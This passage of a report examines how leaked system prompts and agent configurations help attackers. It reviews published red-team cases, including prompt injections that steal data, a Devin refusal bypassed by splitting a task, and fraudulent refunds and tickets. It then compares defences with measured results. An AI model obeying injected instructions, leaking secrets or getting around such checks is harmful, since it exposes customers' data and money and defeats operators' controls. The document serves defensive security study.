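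The attacker may not have needed either name. The agent's job was to consult the account file and fetch customer records, so a hostile email that described the information in plain words might have led the model to use the same file and tool. The Salesforce tool also has a standard name, which an attacker could find in Microsoft's documentation, but the exact file name would be much harder to guess.

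The first reply also showed the attacker that the agent would follow instructions from a stranger and write to an outside address. That was probably more useful than the file name, but the attacker would also have learned it by trying to steal the data immediately. Zenity Labs advises builders to specify which addresses can trigger an agent, which would have stopped this attacker no matter how much they knew about its tools.

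### An assistant that never revealed its system prompt

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a much slower start. Quarkslab, the security company where El Yadini works, tested a customer's support assistant in a pre-production environment, a copy of the system that engineers use before changes go live. The testers made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and all failed. The testers then tried a different kind of request, which failed once before producing the first leak on attempt 131.

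They obtained the names and structure of the agents behind the assistant, the tools, the inputs the model passed to those tools, and the output of a classifier that screened messages for safety. They also obtained retrieved documents, including internal procedures written for support staff, but never the system prompt. If the only measure had been how much of the system prompt they recovered, the defence would have counted as a complete success.

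According to El Yadini, a guardrail written in the system prompt checks the question but not the answer. The assistant refused questions about itself, but the successful requests did not ask about it directly, and nothing checked the model's output. El Yadini does not blame LangChain, the open-source framework behind the assistant, and concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. This is persuasive for tool calls and classifier results, which a customer has no reason to see. For the internal procedures, "only" seems too strong. The developer could also keep confidential documents out of the store that a public assistant searches, which would protect them even if the filter missed something.

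The testers extracted the contents of the knowledge base, but the sequence ended there, without a payment or an altered record. They used the same kind of request for the tools and for the documents, so they probably could have obtained the documents without first asking about the tools. A small script then collected the documents one subject at a time. An outsider could guess many of the subjects. For example, Quarkslab's published reconstruction uses a fictional health insurer, whose customers would naturally ask about claims and coverage.

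That reconstruction has five agents, four tools and four invented procedures, and it runs on GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab does not know which model its customer used. El Yadini warns that the reconstruction shows how the attack works but does not measure how often it succeeded. The testers may have had more freedom to keep trying than a real attacker would. If each failure had carried a 1 percent chance of a permanent ban, an attacker would have had a 27 percent chance of reaching attempt 131.

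### Learning about tools and other agents before misusing them

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes how Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked an application on Amazon Bedrock, a service on which developers can build teams of agents. The target was a public teaching example from Amazon for managing energy use. Its supervisor agent passed work to three specialists, which forecast consumption, advised on solar panels and reduced peak loads.

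The testers had an ordinary user's access to the chatbot. They worked out how the application routed requests, then got the supervisor to describe the specialists. The supervisor's default instructions prohibited it from revealing agents or tools. It withheld the exact names but described the roles closely enough for the testers to direct a message to the specialist they wanted. They obtained a paraphrase of the solar panel agent's instructions, and the purpose, inputs and outputs of the peak-load agent's tools. Finally, they made the solar panel agent create a fraudulent support ticket for a refund and free credits.

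The steps are less closely connected than Unit 42 suggests when it presents them as a progression from limited leakage to serious compromise. The tool details came from the peak-load agent, but the ticket tool belonged to the solar panel agent. The testers could have learned about the ticket tool from the paraphrased instructions or from the public example itself. They had also studied Amazon's default prompt templates, which are the same for every developer who leaves them unchanged. The log shows only that the agent created a ticket with the attacker's text, although Unit 42 writes that the ticket issued a refund. Whether the attacker received any money would depend on how the company handled its tickets.

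The testers had left Amazon's protections off. When they turned on the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, it stopped all of the attacks.

Amit (2026), of Akamai, makes a stronger claim for reconnaissance in *From Recon to Free Flights*, which follows an attacker who wants a free ticket from a fictional travel agent called Varda. The attacker learns that a booking needs a successful payment, which tools Varda uses, what a payment confirmation looks like, and how the system identifies a flight offer. The attacker then convinces the model that a payment has gone through, and Varda issues the ticket.

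Anyone could guess that a travel agency requires payment before it issues a ticket. A customer also doesn't need the offer's internal identifier, since ordinary customers book flights without seeing it. The form of the payment confirmation is harder to guess, and the attacker learns it by making a genuine booking. Amit argues that generic attacks rarely succeed and that reconnaissance makes an attack specific enough to work, but does not compare this attack with a less informed version.

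The decisive weakness was that the flight-booking server accepted a transaction number without checking that the payment existed. That check would have prevented the attacker from getting a ticket, whatever else the attacker knew. Amit recommends adding it, along with Akamai's firewall for AI applications.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) also uses an imaginary travel business. Tenable, a security company, built a booking agent and filled it with invented customer data. The agent would not list its actions when the testers asked plainly, but it did after they reworded the request. Because this happened in December, more than seven months after Microsoft's fix for Zenity's attack, it supports Zenity's warning about other wordings.

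The list contributed little to the attacks that followed. The testers guessed a few consecutive booking numbers, asked for those bookings, and received other customers' card details. Tenable had expected the lookup action to return one booking at a time, but the agent ran it once for each number. The testers also got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to zero. They knew from the list that the agent could edit bookings, but any customer who had changed a travel date would have known that too.

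Reading the configuration mattered more in an attack on Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger read Devin's system prompt and noticed a tool that could make a program on Devin's machine reachable from the internet. He built a web page secretly designed to make Devin publish its files with that tool. Devin refused at first, but complied when he split the task across two pages. Rehberger reported the problem on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report but did not answer his later questions, and he published after more than 120 days.

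Rehberger got the idea for this attack from the system prompt, so disclosure helped him find the weakness. The attack itself may not have needed the tool's name, since Devin already had the tool's description and might have chosen it if told only to make the files available. Customers could also have noticed the tool in use, because Devin uses it to let them try websites it has built. Once someone publishes such a discovery, others can look for the same thing elsewhere. In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, Rehberger again began by extracting the system prompt, and found a tool with almost the same name in another company's agent.

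### Leaving the search to the agent

A test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support tickets and other records, shows what an attacker can do without a list of agents. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's. He put hostile instructions in one of this user's tickets and waited for an administrator to have an agent categorise it. That agent could not carry out the instructions alone, so the platform found a more powerful agent, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket.

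The attacker did not have to name the second agent, because ServiceNow by default puts agents that serve the same chat channel on the same team, and its software searches the team for one that can do the job. The attacker did need the confidential ticket's number, but in the test it came immediately before that of the attacker's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni made an agent give a malicious user an administrator's role.

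ServiceNow replied that the platform was behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni advises companies to put agents with different duties on separate teams and to have a person approve sensitive actions. These measures might have prevented the theft because they limit what a hijacked agent can reach, whereas hiding the list of agents from outsiders would not have prevented it.

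Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* makes the general point that an attacker can combine reconnaissance and delivery in a single piece of content. The reconnaissance then happens inside the application, as in the promptware model. Costello's test shows that an attacker can succeed this way without naming the right agent, but not whether it works as often as an attack that does name it.

### Disclosure without harm, and harm without disclosure

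Pen Test Partners, a British security company, obtained the system prompt of Eurostar's public chatbot and published its findings on 22 December 2025. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists three other weaknesses: a way around the guardrails, a way to run code in the tester's own chat window, and unverified conversation and message IDs.

None of this gave the testers access to customers' data. The chatbot had no connection to it, and TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar said the data was never at risk. The testers did not try one possible next step, opening other people's conversations, which would have been outside the permitted scope. They also warned that the same flaws could become more serious if Eurostar gave the chatbot more to do.

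By contrast, Quarkslab reports that its testers completely took over another customer's live application without learning any of the LLM's configuration. The application displayed the model's output without making it safe, left login cookies poorly protected, and let any logged-in user open any conversation. The testers gained control of the platform when an administrator opened one link. Each of these weaknesses was in ordinary web code, so knowing the system prompt would not have helped.

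### Whether the later step needed the disclosure

The table below applies the same test to each sequence. Most of the answers are judgements, because the testers rarely tried the later step without the information. Only Tenable, which guessed booking numbers, and AppOmni, which searched for a second agent, did so, and both succeeded.

| Sequence | Facts that the later step used | Could the attacker guess them? | Were they public? | Could the agent supply them? |
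|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs, customer records | A file name and a tool name | The tool, probably; the exact file name, no | The tool name only | Probably |
| El Yadini, internal procedures | Subjects to ask about | Many of them | Many of them | Possibly |
| Unit 42, fraudulent ticket | An agent's role and its ticket tool | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Amit, free flight | The payment rule and the form of a confirmation | The rule, yes; the form, perhaps | The rule only | Not without revealing the form |
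| Tenable, card details | Booking numbers | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Embrace The Red, exposed files | A tool that opens the machine to the internet | Unlikely before the report | To customers who saw it in use | Possibly |
| AppOmni, confidential ticket | A ticket number and a suitable agent | The number, yes | Both agents came with the product | It found the agent |

Disclosure seems most useful in the free-flight and exposed-files cases. Amit's attacker needed a detail to make a deception convincing, and Rehberger needed to know that a dangerous capability existed. Finding such a capability is a reason to read a configuration even if the later attack never names the tool. In the other sequences, the attacker could probably have found a substitute for the disclosed fact.

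A substitute might still have required more attempts, which matters if the company monitors for them. Only El Yadini gives a full count of failures before the first success, and those failures came while the testers were trying to obtain the configuration, not while using it.

For the airline's agent, the same test gives different results for different facts. A fraudster could guess that a refund tool exists and leave the agent to find it. An unusual exception in the internal handbook, such as a code that staff enter to waive a fee, would be much harder to guess. An agent that checked the code only against the handbook would be relying on the code staying secret.

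### How testers choose their cases

Zenity Labs, Tenable and Unit 42 all attacked applications that they had set up themselves, and Varda is fictional. Testers who build an agent know its tools before the attack starts, so they can recognise a correct answer and stop when they get one. An outside attacker might waste attempts on tools the agent had made up. McKinsey's real agent may also have had protections that Zenity's simplified replica lacked.

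The testers chose settings in which an attack could succeed. Unit 42 left the guardrail off, and AppOmni's attack required tools that could run without approval. These are realistic mistakes, but the reports do not show how many companies make them.

Most of the authors also work for companies that sell a remedy, such as Akamai's firewall or AppOmni's product for monitoring agents. The writer at Office 365 IT Pros admits to being instinctively suspicious of such reports, but took Zenity's seriously because Microsoft had. Microsoft's response confirms that the vulnerability was real, but doesn't establish whether the attacker needed the discovery phase.

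The largest gap in the published reports is failed tests. If Quarkslab's testers had given up after 100 attempts, they would have had no leak to report, and other teams may have stopped at that point and published nothing. A hostile response can also discourage publication. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Pen Test Partners alleges its researchers were told their actions over the Eurostar chatbot could be viewed as blackmail.

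## Tests of measures against disclosure and its effects

Developers can try to hide an application's configuration, or they can design the application so that disclosure matters less. For example, the airline could tell its agent to keep the refund limit secret, or it could have the payment service reject any refund above the limit. Hiding is easier to test, because an experimenter can put a secret in the prompt and count how often the application reveals it.

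The results depend on how the attacker behaves. Some experimenters send a fixed list of requests, while others use an adaptive attacker, who changes the next request based on the last reply. In the hardest tests, the attacker also knows how the defence works.

### Telling the model to keep a secret

The simplest measure is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal its instructions. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found such instructions effective, but only against requests its researchers wrote by hand. Li and colleagues found that such an instruction greatly weakened every extraction method they tested, including their own, but none of these methods was designed to get past a defence. The share of important terms recovered fell more than the overall similarity.

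The agent built by Zheng and colleagues, which favours strategies that have already worked, was much harder to stop. On four leading models, a plain instruction reduced the quality of its extractions by only 6.0 percent, and a longer one that described known kinds of attack reduced it by 18.4 percent. *PSM* (2025) automates the search for better protective wording by testing candidates on the model itself. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model could use it.

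Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) ran the broadest test, reported in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They gave 363 models the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and told the model never to reveal it in any form. The attacker was an AI agent, guided by a researcher, that could look up new methods and react to refusals. It obtained the code from 296 models. Another 17 could not take part, for reasons such as producing only audio, so the agent succeeded on 86 percent of those it could test.

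The 50 models that kept the code include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. After obtaining codes from the easier models, the team held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that had resisted, and obtained only one more code. This is good evidence that some current models can keep a short secret from a persistent attacker, although an untested method might still work.

The test counted only an exact copy of the random code as a leak, but an attacker can use a rule such as a refund limit in any wording. The airline's agent also has to apply its limit to every claim, whereas the models in the test never had to use the code.

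### Training the model to resist

Training probably explains some of the difference between models. OpenAI teaches its models an instruction hierarchy that ranks system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and then text from tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow this order more reliably in *IH-Challenge* (2026). During training, a second model wrote a message meant to break a higher-ranking instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revised it. A short program then graded GPT-5 Mini's response, for example by checking whether it contained a secret PIN.

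A model could pass many of these tests by refusing every request that mentions a password. The team therefore added harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the prompt described as not confidential, and counted refusing any of them as a failure.

When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, it followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2 percent of the time, up from 63.8 percent before the training. These attacks tested the hierarchy in general, not only secrecy. On TensorTrust, a public test in which the model guards a password, its score with the password in the developer's message rose from 76 to 91 percent. Scores on science and mathematics stayed about the same, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

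Fixed tests can make a model look safer than it is. In an exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tested both companies' models against a standard set of attempts to obtain a password. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all had perfect scores. Yet o3 and Sonnet 4 were among the models that disclosed the code to the adaptive agent of Serpa and colleagues. In a harder test from the OpenAI exercise, Opus 4 once recognised an attack and reasoned that it should not reveal the password, but then printed the password while explaining its decision.

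Newer models are not always better at keeping secrets. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster of the two main GPT-5 models did worse on the company's instruction hierarchy tests, which include prompt extraction. In the test with the 16-character code, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 kept the secret, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 disclosed it. A developer who relies on the model to keep a secret would need to retest it after every upgrade.

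### Filtering replies and detecting probes

An output filter compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks replies that are too similar. Zhang and colleagues tested one that looked for any run of five words from the prompt, and concluded that such filters cannot prevent extraction in general. An attacker who guesses that the filter looks for matching words can ask for the content in another form.

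*PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a subtler filter that estimates how likely the reply would be with and without the system prompt, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the reply reveals too much. If it does, the application writes a new reply using a dummy prompt that contains only general instructions. The attacker then sees an ordinary answer instead of a refusal, because a refusal could confirm that the question was close to the secret.

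A developer can also look for suspicious questions before they reach the model. AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues presented in October 2026, does this in three stages:

1. A small language model scores each message for signs of an extraction attempt.
2. The detector links each message to the most similar earlier one in the session, and a statistical test picks out unusually large groups of closely related messages.
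3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in each of these groups, to separate repeated probing from ordinary work such as revising a document.

In tests where one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught between 91 and 100 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of ordinary messages. It caught every attack hidden among real multi-turn conversations, with a similar rate of false alarms. The first stage alone caught 69 percent of those attacks. The detector added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

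Attacks are probably much rarer on an airline's website. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are probes. A detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 3.4 percent of the rest would raise about 340 false alarms, so only about 3 percent of its alarms would be real. AdvGuard can block the rest of a session after an alarm, so some false alarms could cut off passengers in the middle of a rebooking.

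Nayan and colleagues also put AdvGuard and four other defences in front of two automated attackers that revise their queries after each reply. The ranges below cover both attackers and four models:

| Defence | Prompts recovered word for word | Similarity in meaning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74–98% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 37–95% | 0.64–0.99 |
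| Output filter | 9–33% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Obfuscated prompt | 1–14% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0–3% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 1–9% | 0.02–0.25 |

The four models were GPT-2, Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all much weaker than current commercial models. The attackers adapted to replies and refusals, but the team did not design new attacks around AdvGuard's method.

AdvGuard also has gaps that an attacker could use. It needs 30 related messages before it analyses their pattern, whereas a single request was enough for most of the models that Zheng's team questioned. The test did not cover attackers who spread their questions over several accounts, attackers who infer the prompt from replies to a few ordinary questions, or attacks that arrive through documents or tools.

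Detectors built for other purposes work poorly against extraction queries. Yang and colleagues tested a leading prompt injection detector on their collection of these queries, and it caught only 38.3 percent.

### Replacing the readable prompt

An attacker has less to copy if the model's context contains no readable instructions. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the system prompt with an optimised substitute that makes the model behave similarly but means little to a person. In tests using extraction requests from earlier work, the ordinary prompts often leaked in full. In one example, the obfuscated version yielded only a short piece of role-play without the important instructions. A related method, SysVec, replaces the prompt text with vectors (lists of numbers) added to the model's internal calculations.

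The substitutes hide the prompt well but do not fully reproduce its effects. Yang and colleagues tested seven existing defences on 50 realistic system prompts, with 200 extraction queries for each model and about 5,000 ordinary ones. They also developed their own defence, called AREA. Another LLM scored how much of the prompt leaked and how good the ordinary answers were, both from 1 to 10. Averaging their results over three small open models gives:

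| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality instruction | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| PromptKeeper | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Obfuscated prompt (two models) | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Internal vectors (SysVec) | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| AREA | 1.7 | 6.6 |

PromptKeeper did much worse here than in the test by Nayan and colleagues, and on Llama 3.1 leakage was hardly lower than with an instruction. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of normal answers to open-ended questions, which PromptKeeper misclassifies as leaks. They suggest that the obfuscated prompts and vectors reduce quality because the examples used to train them cannot cover everything a complex prompt does.

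AREA keeps the readable prompt and its confidentiality instruction, and adds a short sequence of trained vectors after them. The design is based on the team's explanation of why plain instructions fail. As a model writes each word, it weights parts of its context differently, and these weights are called attention. If *a* and *b* are the average attention to the confidentiality instruction and to the attacker's query, the instruction's share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). This share tended to be lower when extraction succeeded, often from the first word of the reply. The added vectors raise this share, and their training also rewards refusing extraction attempts and answering ordinary questions as before.

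Yang and colleagues tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. Four kinds of query designed to defeat it produced leakage scores between 1.0 and 1.3, compared with 6.1 to 7.5 without a defence. They then had an LLM revise its queries over many rounds. In the most demanding version, they picked the best queries by comparing the replies with the true prompt, which a real attacker could not do. After 90 rounds, the replies' similarity in meaning to the true prompt had reached about 0.67 out of 1.

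Most of that leakage consisted of paraphrases and general restatements. Limiting leaks to these would do more to keep the exact wording from a competitor than to protect the airline from fraud, since "staff review larger claims, starting at about $200" is as useful to a fraudster as the original sentence. The team acknowledges that its scores do not measure how useful the leaked text is to an attacker.

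These methods are also hard for many developers to use. Preparing AREA takes about nine minutes per prompt on a powerful chip, and the developer has to repeat it when the prompt changes. In their full form, AREA and SysVec need access to the model's internals, which an airline renting a commercial model would not have. But the team also converted AREA and the obfuscated prompts into ordinary text and tested them on three agents. AREA preserved the agents' normal behavior. Obfuscation preserved it only for an agent with a simple persona. It did badly on an agent with complex rules and on one that retrieved documents, and the airline's agent has both rules and retrieval.

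### Controls that do not depend on secrecy

A model that keeps its prompt secret can still follow a malicious instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the 50 models that did not disclose the 16-character code. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, it failed on about 0.05 percent of direct prompt injections by OpenAI's automated attacker, but on 3.77 percent of indirect ones. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 2.5 percent for direct attacks and about 85 percent for indirect ones. These rates come from test environments and do not predict how often real products fail, but they are a reason for developers to set limits outside the model as well.

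Permissions enforced in code are the most direct of these limits. The airline's lookup tool could take the passenger's identity from the website's login system instead of from the model, and return only that passenger's bookings. Even an attacker who had read the complete tool schema could not then retrieve someone else's booking. This check would have stopped Tenable's testers from collecting card details by guessing booking numbers.

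Credentials that never enter the context can't leak from it, but the developer also has to keep them out of any file that a malicious tool could read.

Narrow tools reduce what a hijacked agent can do. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in the coding agent Windsurf, in which an attacker could use knowledge from a leaked prompt to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and send out files containing secrets. If the tool could contact only approved addresses, attackers could not use that route, whether they had read the prompt or guessed that the tool existed. A developer can also limit what reaches the model. Some coding agents, for example, withheld tool descriptions from it.

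An application can require a person's approval for rare and costly actions. The reviewer needs to see the actual details, such as the amount, the booking and the destination account, and not just the agent's summary, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. Serpa and colleagues similarly advise against letting another LLM be the only judge of an important decision. They cite a car dealership whose chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe in 2023. They mention no leaked prompt, and a rule that only a salesperson could agree a price would have made the chatbot's answer harmless.

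The main argument for these controls is based on how they work rather than on measured success rates. If the payment service always rejects a certain refund, attackers fail whether or not they know the configuration, so keeping it secret adds no protection against that refund. This holds only if the code has no mistakes and covers every way to get the money.

### Microsoft's check on each tool call

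Some harmful actions are hard to describe in a fixed rule. For example, an agent that normally emails customer details to the right person may send them to the wrong one after an injection. Microsoft's January 2026 article describes a check that evaluates each action in context. Before a Copilot Studio agent uses a tool or searches its documents, the platform sends the planned action to Microsoft's Defender software, along with its inputs, the results of earlier steps and information about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the action.

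One of the article's three scenarios is the reconnaissance attack described earlier, in which someone probes a public, login-free support chatbot before extracting customer information. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. The attacker may already have learned what the chatbot can access, so the measure limits the use of a disclosure more than it prevents one.

This is a vendor's scenario, not a measured trial. Microsoft gives no figures for how often Defender detects probing, how often it blocks an ordinary customer, or how much delay it adds. Microsoft also does not explain how the check would link the probing to a theft attempted the next day from a different address, which would be difficult on a site with no login.

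In the other two scenarios, Defender has more evidence. An email about an invoice contains hidden instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information, and a shared document contains instructions for an agent to send a confidential file to an outside address. Defender could classify these actions as suspicious from the search terms or the destination, even if it had not detected any earlier probing.

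The company in the reconnaissance scenario could also take a simpler approach by removing customer information from its public chatbot, or by requiring customers to log in and showing them only their own records. Either change would protect the data even if Defender missed every probe.

### Two ways to enforce a refund limit

How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends on where the developer puts a control, as the airline's $200 limit shows. Suppose a fraudster with a $900 booking claims a refund for a flight that was not cancelled. If the limit and the rule about cancelled flights are only in the prompt, the fraudster needs to persuade the model to ignore them. Reading the prompt could show the fraudster which rules to argue around and what the model is told to check first.

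If the payment service rejects automatic refunds above $200, disclosure mainly helps the fraudster learn the largest amount worth claiming. The fraudster can still try for $200, since only the model checks whether the flight was cancelled. To stop such claims, the payment service would also have to look up the flight's status and confirm that the booking has not already been refunded.

The following figures use the same invented success rates as the earlier calculation about secrecy, 2 percent per attempt without the configuration and 10 percent with it. They show the airline's average loss per fraudulent attempt, assuming that the fraudster claims the largest amount the payment service would pay:

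| Where the rules are enforced | Before disclosure | After disclosure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and cancellation rule in the prompt only | $18 | $90 | $72 |
| Limit in the payment service, cancellation rule in the prompt | $4 | $20 | $16 |
| Both in the payment service | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Moving the limit into the payment service reduces the loss even if the prompt becomes public. The airline would lose $20 per attempt with a published prompt and an enforced limit, about the same as the $18 it would lose with a secret prompt and no enforced limit. The $4 figure is probably too high, because a fraudster who had not seen the prompt might waste attempts on larger claims.

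The zeros apply only to this kind of fraud. A fraudster who takes over a passenger's account could still claim a refund for a flight that really was cancelled, and the payment service would approve it. Preventing that would require a further check, such as sending refunds only to the card used to pay for the booking.

### What each approach costs

Hiding the configuration can make an assistant less helpful to honest users. A passenger who asks how large a refund the agent can approve may only want to know whether to wait for a member of staff, but an agent that must keep the limit secret cannot answer. In some cases in OpenAI's tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 protected a password but replaced the refusal specified in the prompt with one of their own. This could cause a fault in an application whose software expects a particular reply.

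Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) studies a large set of recovered system prompts and looks for problems such as outdated references and contradictory instructions. The study was possible only because the prompts had got out. If a contradictory prompt led the airline's agent to refuse valid claims, passengers would see the refusals but could not trace them to the prompt.

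Limits outside the model have a different drawback, because they also block legitimate actions. After GPT-5 uses a connector to read a source such as a user's email, OpenAI restricts its web browsing to stored copies of pages. This prevents the model from sending private data out through a live web request, but the model also can't check anything that has changed since the copy was made. An airline agent with the same restriction could read a passenger's message about a delay and then be unable to look up the new departure time on a live page.

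The refund limit would also make some honest passengers wait. Someone whose $350 flight is cancelled at midnight may have to wait until morning for staff. Raising the limit to $400 would help that passenger but double the most that a fraudster could take in one automatic refund. The airline can estimate both effects from its refund records, and it can let the agent tell passengers what the limit is.
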